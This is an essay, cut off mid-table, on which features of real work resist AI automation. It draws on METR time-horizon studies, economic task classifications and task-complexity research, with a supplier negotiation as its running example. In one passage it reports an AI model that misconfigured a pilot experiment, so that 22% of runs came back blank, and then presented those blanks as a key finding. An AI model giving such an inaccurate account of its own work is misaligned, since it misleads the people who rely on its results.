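# What makes real-world tasks messy, and which kinds of messiness resist automation

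## What makes a task messy rather than hard

How easily a task can be automated depends partly on its length, its intellectual difficulty, and its messiness, which covers the other features that separate real work from a tidy test problem. Messiness has five components, all of which can occur in a single purchasing job: an unclear goal, poor feedback, another party who reacts, tacit knowledge (which people use in their work but have not written down or cannot fully state), and mistakes that nobody can undo.

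Suppose a furniture maker needs 10,000 cardboard boxes and has written offers from ten suppliers. The purchasing manager gives the offers to an AI system and asks it to exclude any supplier that needs more than two weeks, add shipping to each price, and pick the cheapest. Anyone with a spreadsheet can check the answer in a few minutes, and if it's wrong, the manager can give the system the same offers again.

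Now suppose the manager instead writes, "Get us a better deal from our current supplier." "Better" could mean a lower price, longer to pay, faster delivery or a promise of stock during a shortage, and the manager may not know how to trade these off until there is a real offer. Nobody ever learns the lowest price the supplier would have taken, and if the supplier makes up for the discount by using thinner cardboard, the furniture maker finds out months later from customers with scratched tables. The supplier's sales representative is a counterparty, someone who responds to the system and has their own interests, and who can bluff, stall or concede something of no value to the supplier. Much of what the manager knows about this supplier isn't written down, such as that it rushed an order through two winters ago without charging extra, and that its representative becomes more flexible near the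 end of a quarter. And once the system has sent an email threatening to switch suppliers, it can't take the email back and try a friendlier opening on the same person.

A competent buyer might get through all this in an afternoon, but newer AI models showed the least advantage on this kind of work in one recent test. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored models on several families of group task and found negotiations and team decisions the hardest. The leading models beat the average model in every family except negotiation. The test compared models at one moment, so it cannot show whether the gap is closing.

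### How a tidy task becomes a test, and then a lesson

The version with ten written offers would make a good test of an AI system, and explaining why introduces most of the terms needed to discuss the subject.

An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In practice it consists of the model and a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model its tools, passes back the results and repeats the cycle. An evaluation, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) presents one of the best known, assembled at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It has about 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take a skilled person from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour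 task is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster. Scoring is automatic, meaning that a program grades every task without human judgment. Other evaluations rely on people. In the Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare an agent's freelance work with what a paid professional delivered.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs of each task, since the result of a single run would depend a lot on luck. The task must be reset to its starting state before each new run. When the task is a folder of files, this only requires making a fresh copy of the folder.

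Reinforcement learning puts the same ingredients to a different use. A developer lets a model try a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This works best with a reset and with a score that is cheap and hard to fool, so a task that makes a good benchmark usually makes good training material too. A January note on the limits of time-horizon measurements by METR (2026) makes the point bluntly: anything that a program can grade can become a training environment. A developer could generate a million sets of ten supplier offers overnight, each with its correct answer. Nobody can produce a million real suppliers who have all forgotten the previous conversation. (A second AI model could play the supplier. Whether practice against a stand-in carries over to a real counterparty is a question in its own right, and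 a later section takes it up.)

The last basic term is the time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on the tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here the task length $t$ is the time that successful people took, $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted to each agent's results, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When $t$ equals $h$, the inner bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer.

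In early 2025 the paper put the time horizon of the best model, OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a one-week horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for a week.

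### Length is something else

There are good reasons not to read the time horizon as a measure of how much real work AI can take over, or to assume that AI will manage messy tasks once the time horizon is long enough.

METR defines task length narrowly. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. A long task, in METR's sense, is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Such a job can take days and still not be messy if it has a clear goal, a program to test the result and a full backup.

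Many short tasks are messy. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked why nobody had automated email, given that most emails take well under an hour to write and models already wrote them fluently. Its researcher went through some recent messages. Answering one about a possible job required knowing whether the recipient wanted the job and what their week looked like. Following up on a project required knowing what two people had said to each other in conversation. The obstacle was missing information rather than the writing. Models have improved enormously since then, but writing better does not give them access to what happened in a meeting that nobody recorded.

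Even among METR's own tasks, length is an uneven guide to how hard a task is for an AI. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. In the fitted curve, a half-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Difficulty climbs again beyond 30 minutes, and it rises much more between 30 minutes and five hours than between 3 minutes and 30, though both ranges multiply the length by ten.

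None of this proves that messiness explains the difference. Agents fail some tasks for other reasons, such as poor vision. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. But Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for information, and when they rated tasks on sixteen factors of messiness, models did worse on the messier tasks of the same length. The whole collection was fairly clean, though. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, partly to be fair to both people and AI agents, and describes them as much "cleaner" than real paid work. So a time horizon of a week on these tasks mostly describes how agents do on week-long tasks that are similarly clean.

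### Difficulty is something else again

The clearest example of a task that is extremely hard but barely messy is a mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth could, according to these equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that such a "blowup" can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

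OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The task had almost none of the five components of messiness. The goal had been fixed for 26 years. Smithsonian Magazine reduces it to a yes-or-no question, and the official wording sets out four statements, A to D, which OpenAI gave to separate groups of agents. Verification, or checking whether a result is good, did not depend on anyone's opinion, because GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. Scientific American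 wrote that this "all but guarantees its correctness". No one was trying to stop the agents. They could read a stored copy of the internet, which contains a century of written mathematics, and a failed attempt used computing time but did not change the problem.

People guided some of the work. OpenAI's staff noticed that the agents had solved a related problem (the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity), judged that Navier–Stokes now looked the most promising, moved agents over to it and passed useful ideas between groups. No program could have scored these judgments at the time. The dispute over credit that followed was also messy. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that Buckmaster and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this, and Lean can't be used to settle the dispute.

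Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the sort of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and the best met 65% of the standards set for employees. A November follow-up by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found no model up to the employee standard. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra, the same model that put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. This mistake is trivial compared with the mathematics, but it is easier to miss, because a badly set-up experiment still produces a chart, while a gap in a Lean proof stops the proof from passing.

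Agents can sometimes make progress even when the instructions are vague. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor who teaches entrepreneurship, describes telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students, but stopped it, partly out of worry that customers would pay for a poor product. The experiment therefore tested the model on an unclear goal, but not on dealing with customers, waiting months for sales or handling refunds. In another trial, the model's first attempts at a course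 website were accurate but dull, then childish, and Mollick could not always tell whether the cause was a difference in taste, a poor instruction or a weakness in the model. This ambiguity makes messy work harder, because a failure with no clear cause is hard to fix.

### Three ways to resist automation

When people say that a task resists automation, they can mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

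In the plainest sense, a task resists automation if AI cannot do it now. Having current models try the task tests this, but the result can go out of date within months. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models failed at a messy task, which is good evidence about their abilities in November 2026. Epoch AI has already dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time.

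A stronger claim is that present training methods cannot teach the task. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Because the claim is about training methods, a low score today does not establish it, and neither does a high score refute it, since a model can pick up a skill from its other training that nobody could train directly, as seems to have happened with Mollick's business plan. Much of the disagreement about the future of automation is about how far skill gained on checkable tasks transfers to other tasks.

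The third meaning is economic. The AI can do the task, but delegating it takes more human time than it saves. Suppose a person needs time $T$ for a job, an agent gets it right with probability $p$, and checking the agent's result takes time $c$. If the person redoes every failure, the expected human time is $c + (1-p)T$, so delegation saves time only when $c < pT$. With the ten written offers, checking takes minutes, so even an agent that is right half the time is worth using. With the negotiated contract, the manager can hardly judge the deal without working out what a good deal would have been, so $c$ approaches $T$.

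Mistakes that take effect before anyone can check them are worse. Suppose a job takes $T$ hours, and each mistake takes $L$ hours to repair and is one a person would not have made. To save time, the agent has to fail less often than $T/L$. If the job takes two hours and a ruined supplier relationship takes 100 hours to mend, the agent needs a success rate above 98%. These figures are invented, but METR gives the same threshold for some tasks that are hard to check and need high reliability. Almost nobody measures AI at that level of reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, far more than it has.

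Later sections keep the three meanings apart, because a task can resist automation in one sense and not in the others. An agent might already negotiate well with the box supplier but still be too risky for the furniture maker to use, and its developers might have no good way to train it further. Or it might negotiate rather badly and still pay for itself, because the manager never had an afternoon to spare for negotiating.

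## How economists sort tasks by how easily machines do them

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks rather than jobs. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a capability a worker uses to perform tasks. A purchasing manager's job, for example, includes comparing offers, negotiating, approving invoices and calming warehouse staff when supplies run out. Machines can take over one of these tasks without the others. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work even though they could not verify a signature or make conversation.

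Since 2003, economists have explained in several ways what makes a task easy for a machine, and each explanation depends on how people were building machines at the time.

### Routine and nonroutine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. Their first example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. The cards had to specify every step in advance, as programs still did for computers in 2003.

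A task is "routine" in this sense if people can state the rules for doing it, regardless of how common or boring it is. Millions of people drive through city traffic every day, but Autor and colleagues counted it as nonroutine because nobody could state the rules that people use to see. They counted reading the handwriting on a personal check as nonroutine for the same reason. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line was routine. Comparing the furniture maker's ten written offers is also routine, but negotiating with its supplier is not. Of the five components of messiness, tacit knowledge comes closest to this distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks.

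The economists expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make people more productive in nonroutine reasoning, managing and persuading. They expected little effect either way on nonroutine manual work such as driving. Their model of the economy has one equation at its center:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\,L_N^{\beta}$$

Output $Q$ depends on routine labor $L_R$, computing $C$ and nonroutine labor $L_N$. The parameter $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much nonroutine labor matters. Because $L_R$ and $C$ are added together, a unit of computing perfectly substitutes for a unit of routine labor, and no employer will pay a person more for routine work than a computer would cost. Nonroutine labor multiplies the rest, so it becomes more valuable as routine work gets cheaper. Suppose $\beta$ is one half and the price of computing halves. The routine wage halves too, firms use four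 times as much routine input for each unit of nonroutine labor, and the nonroutine wage doubles. Some people move from routine to nonroutine tasks, and computers supply all of the extra routine input.

To test this, Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which US Department of Labor examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations. They converted the ratings to a scale on which the average job of 1960 scores 50. Between 1970 and 1998, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3, while nonroutine analytic work rose by 6.8 and nonroutine interactive work by 11.5. Industries that had relied more on routine tasks in 1960 also used more computers in 1997. An industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher tended to rank 19 points higher in computer use, but the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation among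 140 industries.

The measures behind these results are crude. The economists measured routine manual work with a rating for finger dexterity, which a violin maker needs as much as an assembly worker does. They acknowledged that the dictionary had limited coverage of service jobs and defined some ratings loosely.

### Routine task intensity

David Autor and David Dorn, in a 2013 article on low-skill service jobs, condensed the division into a single number for each occupation $k$, its routine task intensity:

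$$RTI_k = \ln R_k - \ln M_k - \ln A_k$$

$R$, $M$ and $A$ are the occupation's ratings for routine, nonroutine manual and abstract tasks, where "abstract" combines the analytic and interactive kinds. With invented ratings, the index works like this:

| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2.08 − 0 − 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Manager | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1.10 − 0 − 2.08 | −0.98 |
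| Bus driver | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.69 − 1.79 − 0 | −1.10 |

Of the three, the bookkeeper is the one at risk from computers. The manager and the driver look about equally safe, but for unrelated reasons, and a new technology that can plan but not steer would affect them very differently. A small change in a low rating can also move the index a lot. If the bookkeeper starts driving to clients and the manual rating rises from 1 to 2, the index drops by 0.69, though a computer can still do as much of the bookkeeping as before.

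### Suitability for machine learning

Machine learning removed the need for anyone to state the rules, because a program could infer them from examples. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, thought that the routine division had described the earlier wave of automation very well. Demand had fallen for clerks and factory workers in the middle of the wage range, and held up for janitors and physicians at the two ends. But they warned against extrapolating from it, and proposed eight criteria for the tasks that machine learning suited. Most of them touch on messiness:

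| A task suits machine learning if... | Component of messiness |
|---|---|
| its inputs and outputs are well defined | unclear goals |
| large digital sets of examples exist, or someone can create them | tacit knowledge |
| it gives clear feedback, with definable goals and measures | unclear goals, poor feedback |
| it needs no long reasoning that relies on background knowledge or common sense | tacit knowledge, in part |
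| nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision | none |
| people can tolerate errors | actions that cannot be undone |
| the thing to be learned does not change quickly | reacting counterparties, in part |
| it needs no special dexterity or mobility | none |

Feedback matters because it limits what the machine can learn. A program trained on doctors' diagnoses of skin cancer may learn their mistakes too. If it is trained on the results of later biopsies instead, it can become more accurate than the doctors. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell pointed out that an equivalent to the biopsy is hard to find for psychiatric diagnosis, hiring or legal cases.

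Their example of change over time is email spam. Spammers are counterparties in the full sense because they react to the filters, but the filters keep up because new email arrives faster than spammers change their methods. On this account, an opponent who reacts is a problem mainly when they adapt faster than new examples arrive.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, expanded the criteria into 23 statements and applied them to the whole US economy. They used O*NET, the government database that describes occupations by their tasks, skills and working conditions. Their version listed 18,156 tasks for 964 occupations (a summary table in the same article gives 19,612 and 966) and linked the tasks to 2,069 more general activities that occupations share. People recruited through a crowdsourcing website rated each activity against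 every statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The economists combined these ratings into a score for each activity, then used the activity scores to calculate scores for tasks and occupations.

Occupations had similar suitability scores. The average was 3.47, and half fell between 3.40 and 3.50. Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78, and concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9. Individual tasks ranged more widely, from 2.38 to 4.48. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected employers to redesign jobs more often than eliminate them. It is less certain how much the tasks within one job differ, because the article's standard deviation within an occupation, 0.596, is hard to reconcile with its figure of 0.31 for all tasks together.

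There are three reasons to distrust the scores as a guide to automation. First, averaging can hide a single low mark that makes a task unsuitable for machines. A task with the top mark on 22 statements and the bottom mark on tolerance for mistakes would average 4.83, higher than any real task in the data, even if a single mistake would kill someone. The economists tried logical combinations of the scores in a companion paper. Second, rating shared activities leaves out the context that makes work messy, since an activity gets the same score whether or not the person doing it can start over. Third, the raters were not required to know the work.

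Another difficulty is that when a job needs its tasks in fixed proportions, the slowest task limits output, however quickly a machine does the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this point themselves, and they presented the scores as a measure of technical feasibility that leaves out cost, law and organization. They estimated what machines could learn to do without asking whether delegating it would save anyone time.

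### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu (2025) reintroduced cost in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. This gives the rise in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital.

Acemoglu took the inputs from earlier research. AI could affect roughly 20% of tasks, and automating them would be profitable in about 23% of those cases, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. Experiments suggested that AI saves around 30% of the labor on a task, and labor makes up about half of costs, so the cost saving is about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a total saving of about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu's unrounded figure is 0.66%.

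Acemoglu thinks that estimate may still be too high because the experiments mostly covered easy-to-learn tasks. In a hard-to-learn task, the right decision depends on many features of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Some of the relevant context may not be in any file. By this standard, the ten written offers are easy to learn from, while the negotiation with the supplier is hard.

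Allowing for hard-to-learn tasks lowers the ten-year gain from 0.66% to below 0.53%. For example, if 27% of the affected work is hard to learn and saves a quarter as much as the rest, the gain falls to 0.73 + 0.27/4, or about 80%, of its former size, which is 0.53%.

This 0.13-point reduction is small compared with the uncertainty about the other inputs. If automation became profitable for all of the 20% of tasks, not just 23% of them, the same 15% saving would raise productivity by about 3%. The estimate of the savings came from experiments with models that are now several generations old. Acemoglu also left out gains from new and useful kinds of work, and did not expect AI to produce large scientific advances within the decade. So the forecast could be far too low even if the distinction between easy and hard tasks is right.

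### Measuring messiness across a whole economy

Besides crowd ratings, data on messiness come from the US government's O*NET surveys, which ask workers about the conditions of their work. Several items correspond to components of messiness. "Determine Tasks, Priorities and Goals" and "Freedom to Make Decisions" relate to how much someone else has structured the work in advance. "Conflict Situations" and "Level of Competition" concern opposition from other people, and "Consequence of Error" concerns the results of mistakes.

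Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, part of a website that republishes O*NET data, defines this measure as how serious the result would usually be if the worker made a mistake that was not easily correctable. The average rating across 894 occupations is 3.03 out of 5. The importance of being exact or highly accurate has a higher average, 4.17, in Singulariki's *Importance of Being Exact or Accurate*. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a lot of work requires precision even though not every mistake would be disastrous. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Work Context* defines consequence of error in almost the same way, so researchers could study it in more than one country.

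For this question, workers estimate how bad an uncorrectable mistake would be, but not how often their mistakes can't be corrected, which also matters for automation. A job in which one error in a thousand is permanent can score the same as a job in which every error is. The ratings also describe whole occupations, so a surgeon's operations and paperwork get the same rating. None of the items named here covers how soon workers find out whether they did well, or how much of their knowledge is unwritten.

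### How the predictions held up

Programming is the most important task that these schemes wrongly treated as safe. Writing new software means solving novel problems, and in 2003 Autor and colleagues thought very few computer technologies could do that. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell cited programmers as workers whom automation had helped, because demand for them rose as machines took over calculation. Agents now finish week-long software tasks. Driverless taxis also now carry passengers in several cities, although city driving was a standard example of nonroutine work in 2003.

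Both groups limited their claims to the technology of their time. Autor and colleagues added "(yet)" to their sentence about computers and nonroutine cognitive tasks, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell based their criteria on the dominant method, in which a developer collected labeled examples for each task. Language models learn from a huge body of general text and then attempt tasks for which nobody collected examples. This weakened the criterion about data, except for tasks that depend on information nobody recorded.

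The criterion about long reasoning fared worst. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made an exception for chess and Go, because a computer can simulate these games perfectly and so produce millions of examples labeled with the correct result. That exception turned out to be a better guide to what machines can do than the criterion itself. Software with good tests and proofs written in Lean resemble chess because a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem even though it required a very long chain of reasoning and a provably correct answer, which should have counted against it on two of the eight criteria.

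Clear goals and feedback were much better predictors. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell expected machines to take over even creative work, such as designing a heat exchanger, wherever people could specify the goal and a program could evaluate the solutions. Much of what AI has since achieved in mathematics and coding fits that description. Its weak spots in 2026 also fit the prediction, since models failed, for example, to design useful AI evaluations for METR, a job with no such automatic check. These are only a few cases, not a new rating of 18,156 tasks, but Acemoglu used a different line of reasoning to define his category of hard-to-learn tasks and drew nearly the same boundary.

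The early predictions conflict about work with other people. Spice (2017), in *Machine Learning Will Change Jobs*, quotes Mitchell as saying that people whose jobs involve human interaction would become more valuable "because they can't be automated". Yet Mitchell's article with Brynjolfsson listed some kinds of sales and customer service as a good fit for machine learning, because companies hold many chat transcripts that show which answers led to a sale. Negotiation remains hard for the leading models, and it rarely leaves such a clear record of what worked.

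## How ergonomists and decision researchers measure task complexity

Economists sort tasks into types so that they can add them up across an economy. Ergonomists, who study how to fit work and equipment to people, usually start with one job that people keep getting wrong and look for the step that causes the errors. Psychologists who study decisions outside the laboratory have described the conditions in which people make them. The ergonomists and psychologists both had human workers in mind.

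### Breaking a job into goals

Annett and Duncan introduced hierarchical task analysis in 1967 to help train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Older time-and-motion studies timed workers' movements, which showed little about jobs that consisted mostly of watching dials and deciding what to do. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, counts over 30 years of continuous use since then, and the method is now also used to design interfaces and predict errors.

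*Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) defines its basic unit, the "operation", by four things: a goal, an input that starts it, an action, and feedback that shows when the worker has reached the goal. When someone hammers in a nail, the input is a nail that sticks out, the action is a blow, and the feedback is seeing whether the nail is flush with the wood. An analyst splits a large goal into sub-goals, splits those again, and writes a plan for when to carry out the sub-goals in each group. The plan can be to do them in a fixed order, to choose among them depending on circumstances, or to do several at once.

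Here is how an analyst might start on the furniture maker's supplier contract:

- 0 Get a better deal from the current supplier. *Plan: do 1, 2 and 3, and then 4 once both sides agree.*
  - 1 Prepare. *Plan: do these in any order.*
    - 1.1 Look up the current price and terms.
    - 1.2 Get a quote from another supplier.
    - 1.3 Ask the manager what matters most.
  - 2 Send an opening request.
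  - 3 Deal with the reply. *Plan: choose according to the reply.*
    - 3.1 If the supplier refuses, decide whether to threaten to switch.
    - 3.2 If it makes a counter-offer, decide whether that is good enough.
    - 3.3 If it doesn't answer within a week, write again.
  - 4 Put the agreement in writing.

Most of this is easy to break into smaller steps. An analyst could split 1.1 into opening the right folder and finding the right clause, and a new employee could follow the result. This gets harder at step 3, but the choice in the plan doesn't fully explain why. Annett reprints an analysis of a supermarket checkout that includes many choices, such as what to do if the goods are loose, the bar code is missing, or the customer pays by check. The analyst could finish it because customers can pay only in the ways that the shop accepts.

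The supplier can give any answer. Suppose its representative offers 5% off if the furniture maker doubles its order. The buyer now has to find out whether the warehouse has room, a step that appears nowhere in the breakdown. Whatever the buyer writes next will bring another reply, so the analyst can only write "deal with the reply" again, one level down.

The analysis also lacks feedback at 3.2, because nothing shows the buyer that an offer was the best available. Annett recommends asking at the outset what objective evidence would show that a goal has been reached. If nobody can answer, the people who commissioned the work are unclear about its purpose, and the whole analysis is in doubt. Here, the manager has to decide what "better" means before anyone can say what evidence would show "a better deal".

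Annett and Duncan decided when to stop splitting a task into subtasks by multiplying the probability of a failure by its cost. They stopped when the product was acceptably low. If a buyer mistypes an order number 2% of the time and it costs $50 to fix, the expected loss is $1, and typing doesn't need to be split further. If a badly judged threat has a 10% chance of costing $20,000, the expected loss is $2,000, and the analyst should keep splitting. But that step can't be split further, because the right threat depends on what the other person will say. So the rule is good at finding the risky step even when the method can't describe how to do it.

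The method takes more skill than it seems to. Annett describes an experiment in which most students, even after some training, did poorly at analyzing how to paint a door or make a cup of tea. More training helped but didn't remove the problems. Annett also admits that analysts rarely, if ever, report whether the changes they recommended worked.

### Counting acts, cues and links

A breakdown shows the structure of a job but doesn't measure its complexity numerically. *Task complexity* (Wood, 1986) proposed several numerical measures. It described every task by its products, the acts that make them, and the information cues a person needs for each act, then derived three kinds of complexity from these.

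Component complexity is the amount of doing and noticing that the task requires. It adds up the cues for every act in every subtask:

$$TC_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} W_{ij}$$

$W_{ij}$ is the number of cues for act $i$ of subtask $j$, $n_j$ is the number of acts in that subtask, and $p$ is the number of subtasks. Coordinative complexity is about how the acts depend on each other. Its simplest version adds up the links $r_i$ that connect each act to the acts that must come before it:

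$$TC_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Dynamic complexity comes from changes in the world during the task that the worker must notice and adapt to. A simple measure is the sum of the changes in component and coordinative complexity from one stage of the task to the next.

A small version of the negotiation, with one request and one reply, looks like this:

| Stage | Act | Cues | Links to earlier acts |
|---|---|---|---|
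| Before the reply | Read the current contract | 3 (price, delivery, payment terms) | 0 |
| | Read the other supplier's quote | 3 (the same) | 0 |
| | Write the request | 2 (price gap, manager's priority) | 2 |
| After the reply | Check the warehouse | 2 (free space, size of the order) | 0 |
| | Check the cash | 2 (cost of the order, bank balance) | 0 |
| | Write an answer | 3 (the offer, space, cash) | 2 |

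The reply lowers component complexity from 8 to 7 and leaves coordinative complexity at 2, so the dynamic complexity is just 1, even though the reply replaced every act on the buyer's list. If the representative had instead asked the buyer to copy 12 details into a form, the second stage would have 12 cues and no links, and the dynamic complexity would be 4 + 2 = 6. By this count the form is the bigger change, though any computer could fill it in. Dynamic complexity measures how much the amount of work changed, but not whether anyone could have predicted the change.

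Some evidence suggests that the counts track human performance on tasks that don't change while people work on them. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) used Wood's scheme to build three tasks of increasing complexity. People in industry answered questions about company data using either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. Average accuracy fell from 0.89 on the simplest task to 0.85 on the second and 0.49 on the hardest. The chatbot's advantage in accuracy shrank as complexity rose, and on the hardest task its users did slightly worse than the dashboard users, though that last difference could easily be due to chance.

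It's unclear how much of the drop is due to complexity in Wood's sense. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness may have played a part. The simplest task asked for the highest number in a set, which has one right answer, while the other two tasks had several defensible answers. Figliè and colleagues scored people on agreement with the researchers' own solutions, so an unclear goal could explain some of the drop that seems to come from more cues and links. They also deliberately set dynamic complexity to zero, and warned that people who are free to choose their own route through a task may do tasks of different complexity.

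### Lists of what makes tasks complex

In 1988, Campbell traced complexity to the relation between what a person does and what they want. His four sources of complexity are several possible paths to a result, several desired results, conflict between those results, and uncertainty about which path leads where. All four occur in the supplier negotiation. The buyer could ask for a discount or threaten to leave, and doesn't know how the representative will take a threat. The buyer also wants both a low price and thick cardboard, and will probably have to give up some of one for the other. None of these sources depends on the number of acts, so Campbell's list comes closer to describing unclear goals than Wood's formulas do.

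By 2012, when Liu and Li reviewed the subject, they found 24 distinct definitions of task complexity. They reduced the features to ten dimensions:

- size, variety and relationships, meaning how many parts the task has, how different they are and how they connect;
- ambiguity, unreliability and incongruity, meaning that the information is unclear, wrong or inconsistent;
- novelty, variability and time pressure;
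- action complexity, meaning how demanding the actions themselves are.

The lists overlap a good deal. For *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026), Doleh, Somers and Chinnam had language models write 4,238 business decision scenarios and scored each one on the schemes of Wood, Campbell, and Liu and Li. Scenarios that were complex on one scheme were usually complex on the others, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.83. The agreement may partly reflect how language models write, since the prompts asked for simple, moderate or complex scenarios, and longer scenarios scored much higher than shorter ones of the same intended level.

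Doleh and colleagues' fourth measure, the number of elements someone has to keep in mind at once, is closer to what a person experiences. It correlated with the other three at only about 0.3, even after the researchers reversed its scale because simple scenarios were scoring too high. A written scenario also can't include a counterparty who reacts, only mention one.

### Eight features of real decisions

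For decades, most research on decisions took place in laboratories, where people chose from a fixed set of options by weighing the likely results. In 1985 the US Army Research Institute began to fund research meant to be more useful in the field. In 1989 it brought together, in Dayton, Ohio, more than 30 researchers who studied settings such as military operations, medicine, weather forecasting and nuclear plants. The result was Klein, Orasanu and colleagues' *Decision Making in Action* (1993). Its opening chapter, by Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly, lists eight features that real settings tend to have and laboratory studies often leave out.

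One of the chapter's examples comes from Gary Klein's research on fire commanders. A crew arrives at a four-story apartment building. The commander sees no smoke at the front, but looks through a basement window and sees that the laundry chute is burning. The commander sends people in with hoses to put it out from above, but they report that the fire has already passed the second floor. Smoke begins to pour from the eaves. The commander calls for another unit and tells the crew to stop fighting the fire and search every room for people. Everyone gets out, and the building is gutted.

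The fire commanders Klein studied described spending most of their effort working out what kind of fire it was. Experience then suggested one plausible action, which they ran through in their minds to look for bad effects. If they found none, they did it. They wanted an action that would work, not necessarily the best one. Under the laboratory model, they should have listed the options, rated each one on saving lives, saving property and protecting the crew, weighted the ratings and added them up.

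The eight features describe the circumstances that make the laboratory model so hard to apply. Set against the supplier negotiation and the five components of messiness, they look like this:

| Feature | In the supplier negotiation | Component of messiness |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-structured problems | Nobody has listed the options | unclear goals |
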